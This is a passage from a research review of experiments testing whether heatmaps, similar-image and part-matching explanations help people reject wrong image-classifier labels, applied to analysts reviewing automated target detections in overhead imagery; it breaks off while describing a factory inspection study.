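In the experiments closest to a reviewer's job of judging individual detections, people see one photograph with the software's label and say whether the label is right. The photographs show everyday objects, dogs, birds or mushrooms, usually large in the frame, so participants don't have to find a small vehicle in a wide scene or check the position of a box. Nearly all the participants were amateurs at the subject. The results are therefore only a rough guide to overhead imagery, but they do measure how often people accept wrong labels, which is the relevant outcome.

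### Heatmaps and neighbours side by side

In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen recruited 320 lay people online and gave each of them 30 photographs to judge. About half of the participants saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score, then answered yes or no. One group got nothing else. Each of the other groups also got one kind of explanation:

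- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small regions that keep the score highest
- a map of the most conspicuous object, which separate software drew without reference to the classifier
- the three nearest training images with the predicted label

Each of the two sets had 450 images. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 wrongly. The researchers changed the pixels in the other 150 so that the classifier got them wrong, but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They balanced the unaltered images by difficulty and included many correct labels with low confidence and wrong labels with high confidence. This made the confidence score a much worse guide to whether a label was correct than it normally is.

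| Display | Mean accuracy, everyday photographs | Mean accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On everyday photographs, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the object map. Their lead over people shown confidence alone was 3.6 points, or about two standard errors, which is borderline, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen do not report it as significant. On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown confidence alone. People shown Grad-CAM did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be chance. Since two-thirds of the dog labels were wrong, someone who rejected them all without looking would have scored about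 67 per cent, better than any of the groups.

Just before each question, every participant, including those in the confidence-only group, saw a short definition of the predicted class and three randomly chosen training images from it. The experiment therefore measures what the nearest images add for someone who has just seen typical ones. A reviewer without reference pictures might gain more from the nearest images than these participants did.

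### Better judgement or readier acceptance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also report separate results for correct and wrong labels on the unaltered images. The last two columns below give sensitivity (d′) and acceptance threshold (c), calculated here from those results.

| Images and display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
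| Everyday, Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| Everyday, neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs, neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

On everyday photographs, people shown similar images (neighbours) accepted more of the correct labels and fewer of the wrong ones. On photographs of dogs, they accepted about 4 more of every 100 correct labels and 9 more of every 100 wrong ones, so the neighbours made them more lenient but no better at telling the two apart. Grad-CAM heatmaps made people slightly more lenient on both sets. The differences in sensitivity (d′) are only suggestive, because each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

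The conspicuous-object map had the opposite effect when people judged images of dogs. Those who saw it accepted the fewest wrong labels of any group (53.8 per cent), but also the fewest correct ones. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen suggest that this was because the maps looked bad. A display can evidently make people more sceptical even if it contains no information about the model.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also sorted the unaltered dog images into six groups, by confidence and by whether the label was correct, and weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common such images are in the full collection. The result was then quite different. People shown neighbours were 82.88 per cent accurate, compared with 81.14 per cent for the machine alone when it accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5. People shown the confidence alone or a heatmap did worse than the machine.

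The classifier labels about 71 per cent of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People who were shown similar images accepted 97.5 per cent of these labels, up from 86.7 per cent without them, which adds nearly 8 points to overall accuracy when each kind of photograph is weighted by how common it is. They also rejected fewer of the wrong, low-confidence labels (56.0 per cent, down from 67.0), but such photographs are rare and hardly affect the total. Similar images could likewise make a reviewer whose software is usually right more accurate overall, while leading the reviewer to accept more objects wrongly labelled as launchers.

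### Images altered to fool the classifier

The altered images are the closest this experiment comes to testing an adversary. On everyday photographs, people shown neighbours rejected 75.07 per cent of the resulting wrong labels, about 4 percentage points more than people shown confidence alone. On dogs, both Grad-CAM and neighbours tended to make people more likely to accept the wrong label. The published averages imply that people rejected about 68 per cent of these labels with confidence alone, 65 per cent with Grad-CAM and 58 per cent with neighbours.

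These figures probably overstate how well the displays would protect against decoys. An altered photograph of a setter still looks like a setter, so the viewer can check the classification against the dog's appearance, whereas a decoy has to deceive the viewer as well as the classifier.

### Lorikeets, setters and launchers

In one everyday photograph, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The mistake was easy to see because the three neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it tended to whether the label was right or wrong. Neighbours also helped people confirm correct labels that had low confidence, for instance by showing in full the kind of animal that was partly hidden in the photograph.

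When a dog was misclassified, the predicted breed often looked almost identical to the true one, as with a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, so three pictures of the wrong breed seemed to confirm the prediction. The heatmaps were no more helpful, because they marked a broad area of the body and not the features that distinguish the breeds.

Mushrooms complicate this explanation because poisonous species can closely resemble edible ones. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) compared Grad-CAM, nearest neighbours and named visual concepts among 501 people making decisions about mushrooms with a classifier's advice. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied by mushroom. Explanations worked best when they gave people a specific reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a correct one. Whether viewers can see such a reason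 in the pictures may therefore matter more than how difficult the subject is.

Some vehicle types are easy to tell apart, like the lorikeets, and others look alike, like the setters. If the software labels a timber lorry "missile launcher", five pictures of launchers should make the error plain. If it gives a fuel tanker that label, or confuses two models of tank, the neighbours may look much like the vehicle being checked. This is more likely in coarse imagery, where the gap behind a cab or the spacing of the axles may cover only a few pixels. Neighbours from the predicted class are therefore most likely to help with errors that a competent analyst would catch anyway.

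Analysts know vehicles far better than most people know dogs. The experiment offers a weak test of whether such knowledge matters, because participants said before each question whether they knew the class. With confidence alone, they were right about dogs 61.9 per cent of the time when they said they knew the breed and 61.6 per cent when they said they did not. The test is weak because saying that one knows a breed is not comparable to having years of professional training.

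Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the test on everyday photographs with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, and no group saw the model's confidence alone. Unlike these participants, analysts are experts in the objects rather than in how the explanations work.

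### Marking the parts that match

When whole images look deceptively alike, it may help to show which parts the software matched. In 2022, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested displays that mark the five best-matching pairs of patches, known as correspondences. They recruited 709 lay people to judge labels, half of them wrong, for either everyday photographs or birds of 200 species. Some participants saw only a label and confidence score, some saw up to five similar images without markings, and others saw similar images with the matching patches marked.

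The table gives the results for birds, along with those of a 2023 experiment on neighbours from several classes.

| Experiment and display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, confidence only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| 2022, plain neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| 2022, marked correspondences | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |
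| 2023, neighbours from the predicted class | 91.0% | 77.7% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| 2023, neighbours from five likely classes | 79.8% | 50.7% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

People again accepted more wrong labels with plain neighbours than with no explanation. With correspondences, they accepted fewer wrong labels but also rejected about 4 more of every 100 correct ones. Overall accuracy was 69.72 per cent with the better of two correspondence displays, 65.50 per cent with confidence alone and 64.75 per cent with plain neighbours.

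Surprisingly, sensitivity (d′) was highest with plain neighbours. By this measure, those participants could tell correct labels from wrong ones fairly well, but they were strongly inclined to accept any label. The calculation assumes two bell curves of equal width and is less reliable when people accept as many as 96 per cent of correct labels. Each group also judged the output of a different classifier on different images. Still, people with plain neighbours might have done much better if told to be stricter, but nobody tested this.

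Two further groups saw the same images and labels as the correspondence groups but without the marks, which allows a cleaner comparison. For one version of the display, accuracy was 65.72 per cent without the marks and 69.72 per cent with them. For the other, it was 64.12 per cent without the marks and 67.64 per cent with them. Both differences were statistically significant, so the marks themselves improved accuracy on birds.

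Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that the marks gave people reasons to doubt a label, because some fell on the background or on parts of the bird that do little to identify its species. In one case the software mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw correspondences rejected it. The marks also led people to reject a correct label when something hid a telltale feature, such as a sparrow's striped belly.

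In a satellite picture cropped tightly around the detected vehicle, marks could fall on a gravel track and show that the match had little to do with the vehicle.

The marks made no significant difference on everyday photographs, where people did best with confidence alone, averaging 81.56 per cent against 75.76 per cent with plain neighbours. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but the classifier behind the confidence-only display may have made errors that were easier to spot. It is therefore uncertain whether neighbours help on everyday photographs. With both dogs and birds, however, neighbours have made people more likely to accept wrong labels for look-alikes.

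Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also calculated the accuracy when the machine's most confident labels are accepted automatically and people check the rest. For birds, people who saw correspondences raised accuracy from 85.48 per cent for the machine alone to 86.25 per cent. People who saw plain neighbours lowered it from 87.40 to 86.66 per cent. An armed force with too much imagery to check by hand might find this arrangement attractive, but a convincing decoy could get a high confidence score and never reach a reviewer.

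### Showing the likely alternatives

A display can also include images of other classes the object might belong to. In 2023, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues showed 33 lay people five bird images from the predicted species and showed another 27 one image from each of the five most likely species. Both groups judged labels from the same classifier, which makes this comparison fairer than most of the 2022 comparisons.

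People rejected only 22.28 per cent of the wrong labels when they saw images from the predicted species alone, but 49.31 per cent when they saw images from five species. With five species, they accepted fewer of the correct labels (79.78 per cent, down from 90.99), but their overall accuracy rose from 54.55 to 64.58 per cent.

Much of this change came from a stricter threshold for accepting labels. If only the threshold had changed, with people's sensitivity still at 0.58, they would have accepted about 55 per cent of the wrong labels and 76 per cent of the correct ones. They actually accepted 51 and 80 per cent, so the extra species also seem to have improved their judgement a little.

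If the same rates applied to 80 real launchers and 20 false ones, showing several vehicle types instead of one would prevent about five false acceptances but lead the reviewer to reject about nine more real launchers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a missed launcher.

The choice of picture within each class matters too. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tried to improve a bird classifier by reordering its ten best guesses by the similarity of each species' nearest image. When they measured similarity by ordinary feature distance, accuracy fell from 85.83 to 60.20 per cent. When they used a network they had trained to compare pairs of images, it rose to 87.72 per cent. The nearest image by ordinary distance is evidently a poor guide to the right species when several look alike, so a reviewer should not treat the closest-looking row as the answer.

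In a separate test on photographs of 196 car models, the comparison network raised one classifier's accuracy from 89.73 to 91.06 per cent. No people took part, so the test does not show whether the display helps people check vehicles.

### Heatmaps in an image search

Heatmaps have shown a modest benefit in a different task. Vasu and colleagues, at the software company Kitware, asked people to find at least 12 more photographs of an object, such as a fork, in an archive of about 123,000. The program suggested images, the user marked each as relevant or not, and the program used those answers to improve its next suggestions. Each person searched for one object with similarity-based heatmaps and for another without them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA paid for the work.

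The experiment produced 476 data points. With heatmaps, people found an average of 18.9 images for objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, compared with 17.7 without heatmaps. The p-value was 0.09, which Vasu and colleagues counted as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. For small objects, the averages were 18.6 with heatmaps and 17.9 without, with a p-value of 0.18. Heatmaps did not improve results for objects in uncluttered scenes.

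Even the result for cluttered scenes is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the objects for the main experiment using a pilot that had suggested which kinds would benefit from heatmaps. Searches also took longer with heatmaps, at 589 seconds instead of 441. People found 1.9 images a minute with heatmaps and 2.4 without, so those without heatmaps might have found just as many if they had searched for as long.

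The result might be somewhat relevant to searches of satellite archives, because overhead scenes can be cluttered with sheds, lorries and containers, and the vehicles in them are small. It is less relevant to accepting or rejecting a detection, because a user searching for forks can see whether a photograph contains one and uses the heatmap to steer the program.

In the questionnaire, 58 per cent of users agreed that they would rather do the task with heatmaps, and 60 per cent agreed that they would rather do it without them, so their stated preferences do not show whether the maps were worth the time.

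### Whether automatic scores can replace people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually grade heatmaps by formula. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared people's accuracy with three common scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person has drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on images of dogs and for extremal perturbation on both sets of images. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The comparison covered only correctly labelled images, so it does not show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

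*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared seven heatmap scores with the performance of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw one type of heatmap, made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three example maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more images it would label correctly. In both tasks, participants judged the classifier, and no group worked without heatmaps.

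| Heatmap | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single images | Best of the three on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 scores |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 scores |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 scores |

People did best with Grad-CAM by a small margin, although guided backpropagation had the best scores. In the X-ray tests by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced the maps that looked most alike for flawed and sound networks. The three groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the classifier or their satisfaction with the maps, so a satisfaction survey would not have identified the more useful method either.

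Kares and colleagues then tested whether people made better estimates for the classes whose heatmaps scored well. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. But better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME, although both scores are supposed to measure faithfulness. Heatmaps that changed less under small disturbances, a property developers value, were associated with worse estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME. With only 12 classes, a few unusual classes could have produced these patterns, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. Colin and colleagues also found no link between deletion scores and people's performance.

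A newer idea is to replace the participants with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used multimodal models, which process both text and images, to repeat an earlier experiment on how people use AI advice, in which only example-based explanations had improved people's performance. The tasks involved tables of personal data and short biographies, not photographs. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without advice that explanations could hardly help them, which made them poor stand-ins for people who need help. A buyer of ATR software would have the same problem if the models were much more or much less accurate on radar images than the analysts are.

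### Newer classifiers

The 2021 and 2022 experiments used classifiers from the ResNet family, which dates from 2015. The one in the 2021 experiment labelled only 73 per cent of everyday photographs correctly. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes probably comes from confusing things that look alike. If so, the results for dogs and birds are a better guide to current software than those for everyday photographs.

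Two recent experiments used vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and combines information across them. In *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (2025), Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues asked 51 people, most of whom knew a good deal about AI but little about birds, to judge whether a classifier was right. Participants recognised 35.5 per cent of the wrong predictions as wrong when shown a heatmap and the nearest example, 35.1 per cent when shown matching points marked on the bird and the examples, and 46.1 per cent when shown boxes around matching parts. Only 17.6 per cent of participants preferred the boxes, while 41.2 per cent preferred each of the other two displays.

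The poor result for matching points contrasts with the 2022 experiment, in which people shown marked correspondences rejected 53 per cent of wrong labels. One possible reason is that the newer software removes the background before it looks for matches, so its marks cannot fall on a branch or a patch of sky and give the viewer a reason for doubt. Participants rated the quality of the matches at 3.3 out of 4 when the prediction was right and 3.1 when it was wrong. However, each recognition rate is based on fewer than 80 answers, and the two experiments differed in many other ways. For target review, the comparison is an argument against removing the ground from a display merely to make it tidier.

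*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a pilot in which 33 people tried to pick the right bird species from four candidates. They chose correctly 40.4 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 43.4 per cent with a new display that compares parts of the bird with the same parts in a training image. Guessing would give 25 per cent. With 99 answers per display, the sample is too small to tell whether the difference between the displays is real.

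Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so they do not show whether people would have caught more errors with the label and confidence score alone. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how much heatmaps made them trust a classification, but did not have to judge whether it was correct.

*Keeping Parts Honest* also raises a problem with marked parts in newer models. The patches in a transformer exchange information, so the value the software assigns to a bird's beak may depend on the rest of the picture. Covering a part's own pixels with a plain colour left between 12 and 86 per cent of the evidence credited to that part in six existing part-based methods, and at least 66 per cent in five of them. A similar display could mark a launcher's canister when most of the evidence came from the gravel around it.

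## Experiments on how explanations change what people see and believe

A yes-or-no answer does not show whether a reviewer who accepts a wrong detection believes it or has doubts but defers to the software. Other experiments asked people what they themselves saw in a picture, how correct a label seemed, or how accurate they thought a system was. None used overhead imagery, and most participants were lay people, but these experiments come closest to testing whether a display makes a wrong output seem well founded.

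Suppose the software labels a fuel tanker "missile launcher" and shows the reviewer five pictures of launchers and a heatmap with red over the tanker's tank. The reviewer may treat the pictures as further evidence for the label. The red may also hold the reviewer's attention on the tank, which does resemble a launcher's canister, and away from the hoses that would identify the vehicle as a tanker. Or the pictures may loosen the reviewer's standard of similarity, so that more vehicles look like launchers to them.

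These mechanisms call for different remedies. Showing pictures of tankers would balance the apparent evidence, and marking the hoses would redirect attention. If the standard itself shifts, asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing any neighbours would be safer. Such a shift would fit Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence, cited in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), that people's judgements of similarity depend on context.

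### Baseball pictures and their neighbours

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which 149 people recruited online judged 60 photographs, most of them of sport. For each photograph, participants said whether it was about baseball and predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball. They then learned the classifier's answer. Nobody saw neighbours (similar images) in the first block of 20 photographs. In the other two blocks, one group also saw four neighbours under each photograph.

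| | Block 1, no neighbours | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer predicted, of 20: neighbours group | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Classifier's answer predicted, of 20: comparison group | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Own reading correct: neighbours group | 98.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Own reading correct: comparison group | about 98% | about 98% | about 98% |

The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers, but only a little in absolute terms. The classifier labelled 14 photographs in each block correctly, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. People also relied on the neighbours even when those were a poor guide. They tended to predict better than the comparison group when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did.

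Meanwhile, people became worse at saying what was in the photograph, with their error rate rising from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 14. On two photographs, only 73 and 56 per cent of people shown neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99 per cent of the comparison group. Those two photographs account for roughly a third of the total loss in accuracy, so the effect was uneven but not confined to them.

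Glasgow and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class. Their experiment therefore shows that neighbours can mislead people about a photograph they would otherwise read correctly, but not how often this would happen with ordinary photographs. Most neighbours of an ordinary photograph would probably belong to the right class and would not mislead people.

Glasgow and colleagues had to search for their misleading rows of images, but a display that draws only on the predicted class would produce the same kind of row for a wrong detection. For example, it would show a tanker labelled "launcher" alongside only images of launchers.

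The participants did not know the classifier's answer when they judged a photograph, so they were not simply deferring to a label. But they answered both questions about the same photograph, so some may have mixed up the questions or let their guess about the classifier influence their own answer. The neighbours did not make them more confident in their predictions. Their average confidence was 4.75 out of 7, slightly below the comparison group's 4.89.

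The pictures were also easy, and people read them almost perfectly without help. A vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels is harder to identify, so similar images might influence a reviewer more. They might have less influence on an analyst who knows the vehicles well.

### Wrong digits that look less wrong

In several experiments, Eoin Kenny, Courtney Ford and Mark Keane asked people how correct a classification seemed, which can reveal a shift in opinion too small to change a decision. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two of them, in which 349 people in total judged a classifier's readings of handwritten digits. In both, people rated the wrong readings as more correct when they were shown similar examples. They also trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above 4 per cent.

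Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, report three experiments in which the classifier's error rate ranged from 3 to 60 per cent. People who saw similar examples as explanations judged wrong classifications to be more correct than people without explanations did, though they still recognised them as errors. The examples had no such effect on judgements of correct classifications.

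English speakers are already nearly certain about a correctly read digit, so explanations can hardly raise its rating further. The results therefore do not show that similar images affect ratings only when the model is wrong.

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits, but *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested 96 English speakers on both familiar numerals and those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Each reading came with three neighbours, and participants had seen a labelled picture of each numeral beforehand. They identified 77 per cent of the errors in the familiar numerals but only 43 per cent in the Kannada ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the wrong Kannada readings 3.15 on average, slightly on the "correct" side of the midpoint.

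People spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they did not miss the Kannada errors through haste. They rated the neighbours for those errors fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for errors in the familiar numerals. The displays therefore seemed no less useful to them in Kannada, where they missed most of the errors.

Ford and Keane did not test a group without neighbours, so the gap between the scripts may reflect the difficulty of Kannada alone. Their result still suggests that neighbours offer little protection to a person who doesn't know how much a numeral can vary, because that person cannot tell whether a close match is close enough. Someone new to radar would have the same difficulty with a vehicle's changing pattern of bright points. The result is less informative about trained radar analysts.

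### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with prototypes in 19 experiments, each with 50 people. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for the classifier's prediction, then said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

Two of the four explanations were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so its heatmap shows the evidence that was summed to make the prediction. The other two explanations came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the image to learned prototypes. The last column gives sensitivity (d′), calculated here from the published averages.

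| Explanation and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, everyday photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, everyday photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports a conclusion already suggested. But they had no group without explanations, because people given neither an explanation nor a class name would have had no basis for judging. The explanations may therefore have added little to an existing tendency to accept predictions. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen,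 people accepted most wrong dog labels even without an explanation.

The low sensitivity is more informative because it does not depend on how readily people say yes. By design, BagNet's heatmaps accurately show what the model added up, but on everyday photographs they barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. A heatmap can therefore be faithful to the model without helping viewers judge whether its prediction is correct.

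In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. When the classifier was wrong, 53.6 per cent could still tell which class it had chosen.

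Drawing one heatmap for "launcher" and another for "fuel tanker" may therefore show the reviewer which type the model favours without showing which type is on the ground. To tell that, the reviewer would need to know what the marked parts mean, and most of these participants did not know this for birds.

The prototype results are harder to interpret. People's ratings of how similar two parts looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities unreliably, and that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, unlike many of the models. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot tests, partly because the full version of ProtoTree overwhelmed people.

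Participants still valued the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. A buyer who asked analysts which software they preferred might therefore get the less accurate product.

### Wrong advice about reviews and logic questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) included a group that saw no explanations. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone in the main comparisons received an AI system's recommendation and confidence score, and some also received an explanation. For reviews, the software highlighted the words that supported its answer, much as a heatmap marks pixels. For logic questions, it gave a short written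 argument.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people got 89 per cent right with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent with highlights for the recommended answer. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, because the comparison group saw the same advice and confidence scores without explanations.

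On book reviews, by contrast, people shown highlights did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest most people could spot its errors there and learned to rely on it less, because they saw the right answer after every review. Analysts seldom get such quick feedback on a vehicle in a satellite image, so they would have less chance to learn to adjust their reliance. The AI was wrong about only eight reviews of each kind and seven logic questions, so a few unusual items could have produced either pattern.

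Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI in those cases but did not significantly raise their accuracy. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then work out the right answer, and the same would be true for a reviewer who sees images of both launchers and tankers beside an ambiguous vehicle.

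Text and pictures may differ in this respect. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an overview of three studies on mushroom hunting with AI, reports that visual explanations can lead to better-placed trust and better decisions. This agrees with the mushroom results of Humer and colleagues.

### Where the highlight falls

A highlight can also make a system look worse than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 photographs that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. The researchers drew the highlights by hand. One group saw highlights on distinctive features such as ears and snouts, another saw them on background or nondescript fur, and a third saw none. The system was right 95 per cent of the time for half of the students and 70 per cent for the rest.

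The students then predicted whether the system would label 50 new photographs correctly. Those who had seen the meaningless highlights expected significantly more errors than either other group, although all three had watched the system perform equally well. The type of highlight explained more than a quarter of the variation in how far people's estimates were from the truth. Students who saw sensible highlights did not expect the system to do better than those who saw none did.

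So a heatmap on the vehicle does not necessarily inflate a reviewer's opinion of the software. But the experiment had about 20 students per group and used labels that anyone could check at a glance, so it could easily have missed a modest increase. The loss of trust is better established, but whether it is justified depends on the image. Distrust would be reasonable if the heatmap highlighted a gravel track, but not if it highlighted a radar shadow that a newcomer mistook for bare ground.

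Highlights may also make an individual label seem more defensible. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 wrongly labelled photographs, each with its nearest neighbour. For half of them, boxes marked the most important region and the matching part of the neighbour. One photograph, labelled "lemon", showed a pie decorated with lemons, and the box drew attention to the lemons.

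In one of the two sets of photographs, the boxes raised the average rating of such ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. This is weak evidence, because Kenny and colleagues picked out the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings, and their one-tailed p-value of 0.036 would be about 0.07 in the usual two-tailed test. They regard the higher ratings as appropriate because the picture did contain a lemon. The effect would be less welcome to a reviewer of overhead imagery if a box around a real missile canister led the reviewer to accept an ordinary lorry carrying it as a target.

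How software draws a highlight affects whether it seems to fall on the object. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) displayed Grad-CAM maps that matched an object imperfectly as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show or hide each area. Each of the 90 participants saw only one of these styles. For every photograph, they were shown nine versions of the same map with different display settings and selected the ones that captured the object well.

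People accepted an average of 3.59 out of nine versions when the maps spilled beyond the object, compared with 2.41 when the maps covered too little of it. They accepted spillage most often in contour drawings (4.24) and heatmaps (3.90) and least often in masks (2.63), although the model was the same for every style. As the overlap with the object improved, people also accepted more versions of the contours and heatmaps than of the masks.

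This is awkward for overhead imagery, where one cell of a coarse heatmap can cover a car and the ground around it. If reviewers are as forgiving as these participants, they may take a highlighted patch over the car, the track and the verge as a sign that the model recognised the car. A mask might make the extra area more obvious, but it would remove the differences in strength that a heatmap shows. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map fitted the object, so their results do not show whether people are more likely to accept a wrong label when the map seems to fit better.

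### Evidence, attention or a new standard

The idea that explanations act as apparent extra evidence for the machine's answer has the best support. Bansal and colleagues held the advice constant and found that explanations moved people towards it even when it was wrong, at least in two of the three tasks. The digit experiments also support this idea, since similar examples made wrong readings seem more correct even to people who could see that they were wrong.

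The evidence that explanations shift people's attention is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments tracked people's eyes or counted the details they missed. Nourani and colleagues showed that the position of a highlight affects trust in a system, but people may have looked at the whole animal and disliked the explanation. In the baseball experiment, participants who were shown neighbours commented less on equipment and uniforms and more on the classifier. The neighbours may have drawn their attention away from the photograph altogether, which is a different problem from fixing it on one part of the image.

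People misread the baseball photographs before they knew the classifier's answer, and wrong readings of digits seemed more correct beside similar examples. A changed standard of similarity would explain both results, but added evidence would explain them equally well, since a row of baseball pictures is also a hint that the picture above belongs with them.

Taking the neighbours away again could show which of the two explanations is right. If people had treated the neighbours as evidence about each picture, their errors should stop as soon as the neighbours disappeared. If their standard had shifted, they should keep misreading pictures for a while. Glasgow and colleagues kept the neighbours on screen until the end, so we cannot tell from their data. In target review, the answer would determine whether it is enough to hide the similar images until the reviewer has made a first judgement.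 An analyst whose standard had loosened over fifty rows of launchers might misjudge the next tanker before any neighbours appeared.

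## Experiments with clinicians and inspectors

Most participants in the experiments described so far were not experts in the kind of images they judged. Analysts who review targets are trained, so experiments with doctors who read scans and factory workers who inspect products may better indicate how analysts would respond. None of these professionals worked with overhead imagery, but like analysts, they were looking for small, uncommon things in images they had learned to read.

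### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The best result for heatmaps comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave 48 workers photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and 35 minutes to approve or reject them all. Software gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the board differed from a faultless one.

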